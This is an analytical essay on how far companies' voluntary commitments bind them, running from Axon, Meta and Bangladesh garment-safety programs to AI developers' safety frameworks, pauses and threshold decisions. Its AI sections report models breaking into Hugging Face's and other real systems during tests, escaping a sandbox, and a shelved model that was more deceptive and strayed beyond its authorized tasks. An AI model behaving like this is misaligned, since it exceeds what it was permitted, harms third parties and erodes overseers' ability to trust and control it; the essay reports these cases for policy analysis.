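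Smith (2025), in *Exploring the future of responsible facial recognition on body-worn cameras*, argued that the technology had become much more accurate and that the trial was research and "not a launch". He wrote that Axon was proceeding "with insights from" its newer Ethics and Equity Advisory Council, but did not say whether the council had endorsed the trial. Barry Friedman, who chaired the old board, told the Associated Press that a pilot was "a great idea" but that Axon should publish its evidence of improvement. He also said that neither vendors nor police should make this decision alone.

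The board's advice and Smith's promise both applied only to the technology of 2019, so Axon didn't break its word. But in 2019 outside experts judged whether the technology was good enough and published their reasons. In 2025 Axon made that judgment itself and withheld the test results that outsiders would need to check it. Any promise to wait until a product is safe has this weakness if the company also decides what counts as safe.

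A public regulator, Alberta's privacy commissioner, didn't delay the trial either. The province requires a privacy assessment for projects that collect highly sensitive personal data, and her office received one on the day of the announcement. She objected that the trial had started without her approval, but the police said they didn't need it (Biometric Update's *Edmonton police failed to get approval for FRT trial*). She was still reviewing the project in April 2026, more than three months after the trial was due to end, according to Taproot Edmonton's *Headlines* (2026). The city's police commission had no objections.

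Axon (2026) announced a new camera in October with 25 times the AI processing power of earlier models. The announced features include translation and alerts about escalating conflicts, but not face recognition. The extra power is also meant for AI features that don't exist yet, so Axon may need few hardware changes if it later adds face recognition.

### Facebook's votes and Google's council

Facebook once put proposed policy changes to a user vote if they attracted enough comments. Under rules it introduced in 2009, the result was binding if at least 30 percent of users took part and advisory otherwise.

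Facebook users approved new terms of service in a 2009 vote, but turnout fell far short of the 60 million voters needed to make the result binding. A Facebook executive said the company would lower the threshold, according to ITPro's *Facebook vote confirms new terms despite low turnout*, but it was still 30 percent three years later. Researchers had already called the process "democracy theatre", meant to ward off criticism without giving users any control.

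In late 2012 Facebook proposed to end the votes and to make it easier to combine its data with Instagram's. More than 20,000 comments triggered a final vote. ABC News' *Facebook Vote Ends, Along With Your Right to Vote on Facebook* (2012) reported 589,141 votes for keeping the existing policies and 79,731 for the changes, so 88 percent of voters opposed Facebook's plan. But Facebook had a billion users, and a binding result would have required about 300 million voters, roughly 450 times as many as took part. Facebook treated the result as advisory and adopted the changes.

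Facebook had a fair point about representation, since fewer than one user in a thousand voted. Schrage (2012) noted in *Our Site Governance Vote* that the company had publicized the vote by email and in users' news feeds. Facebook had also complained that the system rewarded the quantity of comments over their quality, according to *Facebook vote ends experiment with democracy* (2012), by the news agency AFP.

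The turnout rule was also flawed because it rewarded Facebook's supporters for not voting. Suppose a site has 1,000 users, of whom 250 oppose a change, 100 support it and the rest don't care. If everyone with an opinion votes, turnout is 35 percent and the change is defeated. If the supporters don't vote, turnout is 25 percent and the company can do as it likes. A randomly chosen panel of 500 users would have been more representative and much easier to assemble, but a company that made the panel's decisions binding would sometimes have lost.

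In March 2019, Google named eight people to an external council on AI ethics. More than 2,000 employees signed a petition to remove one of them, Kay Coles James, the president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, because of her positions on transgender rights and immigration. Google dissolved the council on 4 April, about a week after announcing it and before anyone could learn whether the company would follow its advice. The employees had no seat on the council and no formal say in its membership, but Google needed their work. Several AI companies have since set up internal safety advisory groups instead.

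### Meta's Oversight Board

Facebook's parent company, now called Meta, later gave up part of its right to decide. Its Oversight Board began work in 2020 and hears appeals over whether Facebook, Instagram or Threads should have removed a post. Dawn reported that the board's rulings on those posts bind Meta, but its recommendations on broader policy do not. A trust that Meta finances pays for the board, and Meta can't dismiss members for rulings it dislikes.

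A case from Cambodia shows that Meta treats the board's binding rulings differently from its recommendations, even when both rest on the same evidence. In January 2023 Hun Sen, then prime minister, threatened opponents with violence in a video on Facebook, which Meta left up as newsworthy. The board overruled Meta in June and also recommended suspending Hun Sen's accounts for six months. Meta took down the video, as it had bound itself to do, but refused to suspend the accounts, arguing that its rules didn't support doing so.

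According to the Oversight Board's *2024 Annual Report* (2025), Meta had implemented or made progress on 74 percent of the more than 300 recommendations the board had issued since January 2021. One recommendation was to label AI-generated content, which Meta began doing in 2024. The board's own staff compiled the figure, and they require Meta to prove that it has implemented a recommendation.

Meta had responded to 326 recommendations by the end of 2025, according to its separate count in *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* (Turner, 2026). Meta's progress appendix for the second half of 2025 covers 89 of them, presumably because Meta had closed most of the others earlier.

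| Status, second half of 2025 | Transparency | Policy | Enforcement | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Complete | 8 | 6 | 7 | 21 |
| In progress | 2 | 34 | 13 | 49 |
| Long term | 5 | 3 | 9 | 17 |
| No further updates | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Total | 16 | 43 | 30 | 89 |

Meta had completed half of the transparency recommendations on this list but only 14 percent of those on policy. Policy changes may take longer, and many of these recommendations may be recent. Even so, the low policy figure is a reason not to treat the board's 74 percent as a rate of completed reforms, since "progress" can include work that Meta never finishes. Both counts come from organizations that want the board to look effective, and neither separates recommendations Meta resisted from those it was happy to adopt.

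The limits of Meta's Oversight Board were clearest in January 2025, when the company ended its American fact-checking program and loosened its rules on hate speech. Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, said the old system had produced too many mistakes and too much censorship. The board had no power to block or delay the overhaul. That April it criticized Meta for making the changes hastily and issued 17 recommendations (The Star, *Meta’s oversight board rebukes company over policy overhaul*, 2025). On the same day it ordered Meta to remove three posts about the 2024 riots in Britain. Meta had to obey those orders, but it could keep its new policy for billions of users.

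### Why companies keep the final say

Directors are legally responsible for a company, while outside advisers risk little more than embarrassment if they are wrong. Advisers usually work part-time and see only what the company shows them. They also have a weak claim to speak for the public. Axon chose the members of its ethics board, so when they voted 8 to 4, they were not representing the neighborhoods where police would fly the drones.

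A veto can also stop something useful. If Axon's ethics board had held one and been wrong, nobody could have overruled it. Four of the twelve people who voted on Axon's pilot thought it worth trying, and the other eight conceded that a Taser might sometimes be used instead of a gun. Smith defended his announcement by saying that the drone could save lives and that the idea belonged in the public debate on school safety, according to Fronteras Desk's *Axon halts plans for Taser drone as 9 on ethics board resign*.

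These are good reasons for a company to keep the power to decide, but they don't explain why Axon couldn't ask its board about drones in schools before announcing them, particularly as the product was years from sale. They also don't justify leaving the decision to the company when most of the possible harm would fall on people who are neither its customers nor its shareholders.

Meta's example suggests that a company will hand over decisions that cost it little. A ruling on a single post rarely affects revenue, and Meta can point to the board when the result is unpopular. A binding rule on what the company's algorithms promote would be much more expensive.

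### Two safety programs in Bangladesh

Clothing brands faced a more expensive commitment after April 2013, when the Rana Plaza building in Bangladesh collapsed and killed more than 1,100 people, mostly garment workers. Two groups of brands set up five-year programs to inspect their supplier factories and get them repaired. One, the Accord, was a contract between mostly European brands and two global union federations, IndustriALL and UNI. The other, the Alliance, was an agreement among North American companies, including Walmart and Gap. The table uses each program's own figures, which are approximate for the Accord.

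| | Accord | Alliance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Parties | More than 200 brands and two global union federations | About 30 companies |
| Governing body | Equal numbers of company and union representatives, with a neutral chair from the International Labour Organization | Company representatives and outside directors, with an independent chair |
| What unions could do if a brand broke its promise | Take it to binding arbitration | Complain publicly |
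| Factories covered | About 1,600 | About 700 |
| Repairs completed by the end of 2018 | About 90 percent | 93 percent |

On these figures, the Alliance, which companies controlled, did as well as the Accord, which unions could enforce. That counts in the Alliance's favor, and it fits the idea that companies will act on safety when another disaster would be ruinous for them. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of company control, because brands chose which program to join and the two groups had different suppliers from the start. Several hundred factories belonged to both, so an inspection or repair under one program could also improve the other's results. The Alliance might also have been less strict if critics had not been able to compare it with the Accord.

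The percentages also depend on which factories each program counted. Suppose ten factories each need ten repairs. Eight complete all of them and two do nothing, so the repair rate is 80 percent. If the program expels the two that did nothing, the rate rises to 100 percent without any more repairs. Both programs cut off factories that refused to make repairs, and the Alliance had suspended more than 170 by the time it closed.

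That threat is probably a large part of why both programs worked. Under either one, a factory owner who didn't install fire doors could lose major customers, so the factories faced a binding limit. The programs differed mainly in who could hold the brands to their commitments.

The unions used that power twice. They accused two brands of failing to make suppliers meet repair deadlines and of failing to negotiate terms that would let the suppliers afford the work. In September 2017, the arbitrators agreed to hear the claims, according to Freshfields' *Arbitrations commenced by workers' unions under the 2013 Bangladesh Accord*. One brand settled that December and the other in January 2018. IndustriALL announced that the second brand had agreed to pay $2 million toward repairs at more than 150 factories and $300,000 to a fund for the unions' work in supply chains. The tribunal formally closed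 both cases in July 2018 (Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Bangladesh Accord Arbitrations* (2018)).

The settlement was worth at most about $13,000 per factory, which would not pay for much structural work. Confidentiality terms also kept the brands' names secret, so the cases did less to warn other companies than a public ruling would have. Arbitration also cost money, and the unions relied on lawyers who worked for free, as they acknowledged in IndustriALL's *Bangladesh Accord arbitration cases*. Still, no union could have brought such a claim against a member of the Alliance.

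The best causal evidence from either program comes from the Alliance, and it favors consultation. The economist Laura Boudreau worked with the Alliance's member companies on an experiment in 84 factories. Bangladeshi law required factories to have safety committees of workers and managers, but many didn't comply properly. Boudreau randomly chose which factories the buyers would press to comply. In those factories, compliance improved and measured safety rose slightly, with no loss of wages, jobs or productivity. The gains were larger in factories that were already better managed. So a committee can make a workplace safer, although these factories had to take theirs seriously because the buyers were checking.

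The Accord could use its enforcement powers only as long as the state allowed it to. In 2020, after a long court fight in Bangladesh, the Accord handed over its inspections to a national council in which factory owners, brands and unions each hold a third of the seats. The brands' contract with the unions continued under a new agreement, but factory owners now had a say in how inspectors treated them.

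### Multi-stakeholder initiatives and the EU's directive

The Accord was unusual among the many bodies that bring companies and their critics together to set standards. MSI Integrity's *Not Fit-for-Purpose* (2020) examined forty of these multi-stakeholder initiatives, in industries from palm oil to mining. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *MSI Integrity report finds corporate oversight initiatives fail to detect, remedy abuses* reports that, after ten years of research, MSI Integrity concluded that the initiatives can be valuable for "learning, dialogue, and trust-building" but that nobody should rely on them to protect human rights. Few gave the people at risk a seat on the governing body, and companies often had enough votes to block a strict rule.

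A reply in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Time to bury MSIs?* defended four initiatives as having highly developed accountability mechanisms and filling gaps that governments leave, but conceded that all four had been inconsistent. Both views can be right because, as Egorov and Harstad's model suggests, a weak initiative may be better than nothing where the government doesn't enforce its own laws, but is harder to defend where the government is ready to legislate.

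The European Union's Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive of 2024 requires large companies to look for human rights abuses and environmental damage in their operations and supply chains, and to take appropriate steps to prevent or end them. It also requires them to consult stakeholders when they gather information about harm, draw up plans to deal with it, decide whether to suspend or end a business relationship, choose remedies, or design indicators to monitor progress.

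The European Commission proposed to shrink these duties in February 2025, arguing that they were too costly for European companies. Parliament and the member states agreed on a revised version that December, and it took effect in March 2026. Companies no longer have to consult stakeholders about suspending a supplier or about monitoring indicators. The definition of a stakeholder now centers on workers, their representatives, and directly affected people or communities, so consumers and campaign groups have lost their own right to be consulted. The directive now applies only to companies with more than 5,000 employees and €1.5 billion in sales, up from 1,000 employees and €450 million, and they don't have to comply until July 2029.

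There is a case for narrowing the list of stakeholders, because a company that must hear everyone can bury the objections of the people most at risk. Dropping the consultation on suspensions is harder to defend. Workers may lose their jobs if a European brand suspends orders from a dangerous factory, or be hurt if it keeps buying, and they know more than the brand about which is worse.

The directive never let stakeholders veto a company's decision, so its effect depends on the duty to prevent harm and on who can enforce that duty. National regulators can still fine a company that neglects it. But the revision removed the EU-wide rule that would have let victims sue for damages, so each member state can now decide whether a garment worker injured in a supplier's factory can sue the brand.

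## How far do AI companies' safety frameworks limit what they build and release?

An AI company's safety framework can promise more than an advisory board does, because the company can use it to rule out some things it may later want to do. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first such framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. Eleven other companies have since adopted similar ones, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund from the research institute GovAI. Some governments now require large developers to publish a framework, but each company still writes its own and can revise it.

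### The original design

Anthropic built its policy on what it calls if-then commitments. It described a dangerous capability, such as giving someone with basic scientific training serious help in making a biological weapon, and listed the safeguards a model with that capability would need. If a model reached that capability before the safeguards were ready, Anthropic would pause development and deployment until they were.

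Anthropic grouped its safeguards into "AI Safety Levels", or ASLs. ASL-3 includes filters that block dangerous requests and answers, and protection against theft of a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. A thief with the weights could run the model without the filters. The company deliberately left ASL-4 and above largely undefined until it knew more about what future models could do.

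The pause commitment was a substantive promise, but nobody outside Anthropic could enforce it, so it fell short of a binding limit.

A promise to pause until safeguards are ready can change a company's behavior even if the pause never happens. Suppose a company expects a model to cross a threshold in June, but its safeguards won't be ready until September. Keeping the promise would cost it three months of sales. If it moves engineers to the safeguards in January and finishes by June, it loses no sales, and the public gets safeguards that might otherwise have come later or not at all.

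Anthropic (2026) reports that, to meet its policy's ASL-3 standard, it developed more accurate filters against questions about chemical and biological weapons. It says it activated the safeguards in May 2025, at what it considered a reasonable cost, without being certain that its models had crossed the threshold that required them. Anthropic might have built such filters anyway, to avoid a scandal, but the policy gave its safety staff a requirement that the rest of the company had already accepted.

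### How the promise loosened

The first version of Anthropic's pause commitment, from 2023, allowed the company to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor scaling up AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. In version 2, from October 2024, Anthropic widened this exception to apply if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic would then also make the case for regulation to the US government.

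The kind of emergency described in 2023 might never happen, but rivals with weaker safeguards are common in a competitive industry, so the new wording made the whole commitment depend on what other companies did. Yet the clause was in a footnote, and Williams and Freund write that many people thought the pause commitment was binding and that Anthropic did not correct them.

Anthropic also adjusted several requirements as it approached them. Its review of the policy's first year, disclosed in October 2024, found four shortfalls. One set of tests had finished three days late, some tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, and one group had not been designed to show the required safety margin. The company had also changed a test of autonomy without updating the policy, though an ambiguous rule might have required an update. It judged that none of this put anyone at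 much risk, which seems fair. But it resolved two of the problems by relaxing the rules, doubling the interval between tests from three months to six and replacing the numerical safety margin with a more general requirement.

In March 2025 Anthropic dropped a promise to define the tests for each safety level before building models at the level below. On 14 May 2025 it narrowed the ASL-3 security standard, which no longer required protection against theft by sophisticated insiders, and it activated ASL-3 later that month. Anthropic argued that few employees could steal a model and that the danger came mainly from large numbers of users getting around the filters. That argument may well be right, but a company that can edit the standard days before it applies has made a much weaker promise than one that needs somebody else's agreement to change it.

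The next threshold concerned AI that does AI research. If a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher, Anthropic had to write an "affirmative case" identifying the main risks of the model pursuing goals its developers did not intend and explaining how the company had reduced them. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed this threshold, but acknowledged that this was becoming hard to rule out with confidence. It published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model anyway. Two weeks later it abolished the threshold in a complete rewrite of the policy.

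### What version 3.0 changed

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) took effect on 24 February 2026 without the pause commitment. Anthropic moved its most demanding safeguards, including security strong enough to stop state-backed hackers from stealing a model, into recommendations for the whole industry. It now promises to work toward these and advocate for them, but not to follow them if other companies don't.

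Williams and Freund describe the difference as a change in starting point. Under the old policy, Anthropic began with strong safeguards and could lower them if competitors had weaker ones. It now begins with weaker safeguards and will add stronger ones if competitors do, or if it has a clear lead. Anthropic did not remove any protection already in place.

In return, the company now requires itself to publish a Risk Report every three to six months. The report assesses the overall danger from its models, including some it uses only internally, and explains why the company thinks the benefits justify going ahead. The company must also keep a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals that it calls "not hard commitments".

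Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) states that its models are very unlikely to have severe hidden flaws in their goals that show up in all settings. If they did, however, Anthropic considered it only "somewhat likely" that its safeguards would prevent a catastrophe. A legislator or competitor could learn more from that admission than from a promise to keep risks acceptable, but nothing in Anthropic's policy requires the company to stop because of it.

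The roadmap has produced some results, though Anthropic set the goals and judged for itself whether it had met them. By April 2026 it had launched the ambitious security research projects it had planned and finished an internal report on data retention. In October it completed an automated system for finding ways around its biological weapons filters, nearly three months early, according to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*. The system was meant to match or beat the hundreds of outsiders who take part in the company's bug bounties, which pay for finding such weaknesses.

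Anthropic revised the policy four more times by 8 July 2026, and version 3.4 was still in force in early December. The revisions tightened some oversight provisions and loosened others. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of outside trustees that elects most of Anthropic's board, gained the power to demand an external review and to approve the reviewers. But Anthropic no longer has to share unredacted Risk Reports with all staff who have regular clearance, and the minimum is now 200 people.

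### What remains unconditional

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) contains several promises that do not depend on competitors. The company will:

- keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3 against the use of its models for chemical and biological weapons;
- publish Risk Reports and disclose where it has redacted them;
- once AI dramatically speeds up AI research, keep and analyze records of all critical development work, test its models' alignment systematically, and carry out major security research;
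- get an outside review if a report covers a model past that threshold and the redactions prevent readers from judging its conclusions; and
- let staff report violations anonymously and hire a third party about once a year to check whether it followed its main procedures.

The first of these promises restricts which models Anthropic can release and how, while the others mostly concern information, research and oversight. The annual check explicitly covers procedure, not whether the results were safe. Williams and Freund add that it is unclear whether Anthropic would pause even if it failed to meet its unconditional commitments.

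Anthropic still promises to delay development in two situations. One is when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match a model past the automated-research threshold. The other is when it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong case that the model is safe, and Anthropic's own safeguards are worse. The company concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether either situation applies. Anthropic has no duty to delay in the most worrying case, where several companies are close together and at least one is careless.

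### Would a pause by one company help?

Anthropic's main reason for the rewrite was that a company that stops alone may leave the world less safe. Less careful developers would set the pace, and the company that stopped would lose its influence over the industry and its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models.

Whether this is right depends on how competitors react. Suppose a careful company adds 1 percentage point to the chance of a catastrophe and two less careful ones add 3 points each, for a total of 7. If the careful company stops and nothing else changes, the total falls to 6. If the other two respond by taking less care and add 4 points each, the total rises to 8. The total stays at 7 if they add 3.5 points each. Anthropic gives plausible reasons to expect some increase in the risk from competitors, but has not shown that it would outweigh the risk from Anthropic's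 own models.

Every company can also present itself as the careful one. If all three reason this way, none of them will stop, even though each would prefer that they all did. Anthropic recognizes this and says the best solution is probably for third parties to judge the safety of all frontier developers.

Another reason for the rewrite was that the old thresholds gave Anthropic a motive not to declare them crossed. Suppose its staff think there is a 40 percent chance that a model has passed a threshold. If a declaration means adding filters that are nearly ready, they can err on the side of caution, as Anthropic did with ASL-3. But if it means halting the company's main business for a year, managers will look hard for evidence that the model has not passed the threshold.

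That evidence is often available, because the tests are inconclusive. Anthropic's models pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can no longer argue that the risk is low. But passing doesn't show that a model would help someone make a weapon. Anthropic supported an extensive laboratory trial to find out, but the results were also ambiguous. Such studies also take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

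Removing the consequence of declaring a threshold crossed makes an honest declaration easier, but it also removes much of the reason for having a threshold. Anthropic could instead have kept the consequence and let an independent evaluator decide whether a model had crossed the threshold, although it says that no well-established organizations yet exist even to review its reports.

Williams and Freund object that dropping the pause commitment makes Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, because breaking that commitment would have brought public scrutiny and perhaps regulation. They say an actual pause would have been a credible warning to governments, while a report that admits to high risk and then justifies going ahead would attract less attention. They worry that other companies will weaken their own promises without publishing more in return. They also argue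 that Anthropic could have made further commitments with little sacrifice, such as setting a minimum budget for its safety goals or requiring board approval before it releases its most capable models.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter about AI, saw the rewrite as a matter of trust, because a company that withdraws a promise shortly before it might become hard to keep gives outsiders a reason to discount its next one. Williams and Freund share some of this concern, but their view became more positive over time. They had always doubted that Anthropic would pause, and they think openly dropping a commitment is better than keeping it and using the escape clause when the time comes.

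Their argument justifies dropping a promise that Anthropic would not have kept, but it doesn't explain why the company didn't replace the promise with a smaller one it could keep, such as a pause of up to two months when a model crosses a threshold. Nine months later, Anthropic voluntarily delayed a training run for about that long.

### Who decides

The table compares Anthropic's policy of July 2026, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025. All three companies revise their frameworks often. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI was rewriting its framework in August 2026, so the OpenAI column shows the rules that applied before that rewrite.

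| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who advises | Internal experts, other staff and usually some trusted outsiders | An internal Safety Advisory Group | Internal safety and testing teams |
| Who decides | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | The chief executive or someone he designates | Internal councils, such as the AGI Safety Council |
| Who else must approve | The board and the trust, but only if the case for going ahead relies heavily on competitors' risks | Nobody beforehand, though the board can reverse a decision | Nobody outside the company |
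| Who reviews from outside | Independent experts, if a model is past the automated-research threshold and the public report is heavily redacted, or if the trust asks | Outside testers or experts, if OpenAI chooses | Outside testers, if the company chooses |
| Who can amend the framework | The board, after consulting the trust | OpenAI's leadership, on the advisory group's recommendation | The company itself |

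None of these frameworks gives a regulator or outside reviewer the right to decide what a company builds or releases. Anthropic's trust comes closest, with a right to consent when the company justifies a risk by pointing to competitors and a right to be consulted when the board amends the policy. But executives approve the Risk Report, so they have considerable control over whether it relies on that justification. The trust's power to elect directors may give it more influence than either right.

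Google DeepMind and OpenAI followed Anthropic in making their promises depend on competitors. In February 2025 Google DeepMind wrote that its adoption of its own safeguards might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. Two months later OpenAI allowed itself to loosen its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. To do so, it would have to confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and conclude that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

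### A threshold crossed

In November 2026 Anthropic announced that it had met its threshold for automated AI research, which requires the most demanding safeguards in its policy. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reported that the announcement came in an amendment to the company's stock offering prospectus.

A company meets the threshold if AI systems could replace all its researchers at a competitive cost, or if automation plausibly accounts for a substantial part of a doubling in the pace of AI progress. The trend must also seem likely to accelerate further. If a measure of AI capability normally grows by a factor of g each year, and the pace speeds up by a factor of a, then

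growth in one year = gᵃ.

In Anthropic's example, g is 9, so the threshold of a = 2 corresponds to 81-fold growth in a year. The threshold represents a doubling of the pace of progress, not of researchers' productivity.

In its August Risk Report, Anthropic put the acceleration at "less than a factor of 2". The nonprofit evaluator METR reviewed an unredacted version and calculated from the company's figures that the factor was 1.97, which would mean growth of about 76 times in the example. METR thought the public version understated the acceleration and that Anthropic might plausibly have crossed the threshold by 15 July. Most of the relevant researchers at both organizations, however, leaned toward thinking it had not.

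On 10 November Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold, citing what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. A day earlier it had judged that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold by itself. Zinner points out that both statements can be true. But Anthropic did not disclose which future models it meant or how much acceleration it expected, so the public can't check the forecast.

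Anthropic's early announcement that it had crossed the threshold counts in favor of the new policy, since a company facing an automatic pause would have had a strong reason to wait for proof. Outside pressure may also have contributed. METR had published its review five days before, and a company that misleads investors in a prospectus can face lawsuits. Neither can fully explain the announcement, because Anthropic had already warned in an earlier version of the prospectus that it might "imminently" meet the threshold.

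The determination triggered the security research, record-keeping, alignment tests and reporting that Anthropic had promised, but no automatic delay. Under version 2.2, a similar threshold required security good enough to stop state-backed thieves. Unless its security already met that standard, Anthropic would have had to pause or invoke the escape clause. We can't know which it would have chosen, or whether it would have declared the threshold crossed.

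In the same prospectus, Anthropic told investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened, and later added that this had already occurred. This is a problem for every if-then commitment, because a promise to act at a threshold doesn't help much if the company learns only months later that it crossed the threshold.

### OpenAI's pauses and the shelved model

In July 2026, during an internal test of their hacking skills, OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk* (Constantin, 2026) reports that on 7 August OpenAI announced it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in an upcoming model called Astra and was pausing some work.

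On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cited both developments as signs of growing risk. The company had paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on its latest deployment models. Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI pauses major AI training run over cyber risks* reported that the largest planned run was still on hold, while smaller ones continued. OpenAI also expanded its monitoring, which added about 20 percent in computing overhead, Constantin reported.

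OpenAI's pause is the clearest case in which a framework's text called for what the company did. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) linked the pause to an unreleased model's escape from its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. OpenAI's 2025 framework required the company to halt further development if a model had critical cyber capabilities, until it had specified adequate safeguards. But the breach at Hugging Face would have been a strong reason to stop and fix the test environment even without a framework.

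OpenAI also began rewriting the framework while deciding what to do with Astra, the model that had tested it. This may have been sensible, since the 2025 text did not specify the safeguards for critical models, but it also let the company set the conditions for going ahead when it already had a model waiting. By 1 September OpenAI was preparing a broad release of Astra, with its most powerful cyber tools limited to a small group of testers, according to Fried (2026), in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber capabilities*. The episode delayed the model and restricted some of its uses but did not prevent its release.

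OpenAI went further with the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, and shelved its planned October release. The company's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026). The Wall Street Journal had reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks it was authorized to do.

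The decision matters because companies usually find it hardest to stop when they have a finished product and a release date, as OpenAI did. The old framework probably did not require the decision, because its formal thresholds covered biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself, but not deception. Company judgment therefore seems the best explanation, whether or not the rewritten framework added a rule on alignment.

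OpenAI also had commercial reasons for its decision. Customers don't want an agent that exceeds its instructions, and another incident so soon after Hugging Face would have been very damaging. In the earlier decision rule, the tests lowered V, the company's own gain from deployment, and the recent breach raised the expected penalty. The sacrifice was also limited, since the company released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, as Mowshowitz noted in *AI #195* (2026). The decision still matters, but these circumstances make it weak evidence that OpenAI would shelve a model that was profitable, reliable for customers and dangerous mainly to other people.

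### Anthropic's delayed training run

Like OpenAI, Anthropic paused some work in 2026 after an accident. Its models had gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during security tests, partly because an outside company had misconfigured a test environment. Anthropic suspended outside cyber tests of unreleased models and some of its riskier training, most of which had resumed by 1 September, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic Spotted Unauthorized Actions By Agents* (2026).

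On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced the company's later delay, which did not follow an accident. Anthropic had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. The company would also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into AI capabilities. Amodei (2026) presented these measures in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* as voluntary first steps toward the legislation he was proposing.

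Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic had also paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safeguards could keep up. The pause was to last until the company's filters against misuse had improved, so it worked much like the original if-then commitment, except that Anthropic had not promised it in advance.

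The Responsible Scaling Policy did not clearly require any of these steps. Anthropic had met its automated-research threshold three weeks earlier, but the policy requires a delay only in two situations, both of which depend on competitors. Amodei did not claim that either applied. Since version 3.1, the policy has explicitly left the company free to pause whenever it sees fit. The delay therefore looks like a decision by Anthropic's leaders, who may also have wanted to strengthen their case for a law that would slow competitors equally.

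Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (December 2026) that the six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of 2 to 3 days. A delay to one training run can have so little effect because the company's smaller-scale research and the work at other companies continue in the meantime.

The delay's value depends on what Anthropic does with the six weeks as well as on their length. If the company closes a gap through which someone could have stolen the model, it will have reduced the risk even if dangerous capabilities arrive almost on schedule. It has not yet had a chance to report on its use of the time.

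These episodes are also relevant to Anthropic's argument against pausing alone. Both companies stopped some of their most valuable work in 2026 without a guarantee that competitors would do the same, so a short pause by one company is possible, but this doesn't show that a company could sustain a pause for a year. Amodei still calls a general halt to AI development infeasible and undesirable. He does write in an essay that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe AI could not be built safely, but the company's policy doesn't require it to.

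### Did companies keep earlier voluntary promises?

Seven AI companies made eight voluntary commitments at the White House in July 2023, and nine more companies joined over the following year. Their promises included testing models before release, protecting the weights from theft, and developing ways to mark AI-generated content. Jennifer Wang and colleagues scored all 16 companies in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025). They broke the commitments into specific actions and checked public documents for evidence that each company had taken them.

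OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, and the average was a little over half. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17 percent. Eleven of the 16 scored zero on this, so the other five averaged about 54 percent.

This method measures what companies disclose, which can differ from what they do. A company with excellent security could score zero because it withheld details that would help thieves, and a company that publishes a good policy but ignores it could score well. Low scores are still informative, because outsiders can't rely on a promise they have no way to check. A high score also doesn't show that the commitment caused the behavior, since many of these companies were already testing their models in 2023.

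At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks by February 2025. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), by Lily Stelling and colleagues, graded the 12 frameworks that existed against 65 criteria from risk management in industries where accidents kill people. Scores ranged from 8 to 35 percent. A company that combined the best practices from all 12 would have scored 52 percent, which suggests that companies could improve their frameworks a good deal by copying each other. The scores measure only what the companies wrote, and the criteria may be too strict for a technology that nobody yet knows how to test well.

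Elon Musk's xAI missed its own May 2025 deadline for a final safety framework and published one that August. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025, weeks before it published the model's safety documentation. Sixty British parliamentarians signed a letter accusing Google of breaking the Seoul commitments, which Google said it was honoring. The dispute was partly over whether an "experimental" version open to the public counted as a release, and no one had the authority to settle it.

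OpenAI made a more expensive promise in July 2023, when it pledged a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to research on controlling AI systems smarter than people. This is close to the minimum budget that Williams and Freund recommend. But Fortune reported in May 2024, citing people familiar with the work, that the research team had never received anything near that amount and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests. OpenAI had given itself four years to spend the computing power, so it had not yet missed a deadline, but it disbanded the team in less than a year.

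## Do laws that require safety frameworks make them binding?

OpenAI's pledge of computing power was voluntary, so no regulator could enforce it. But since January 2026, California has been able to seek fines from large AI companies that break their own published safety frameworks. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws, and the European Union has stricter rules. The American laws let states enforce a company's framework, but the company still decides which commitments to include in it.

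### Four kinds of duty

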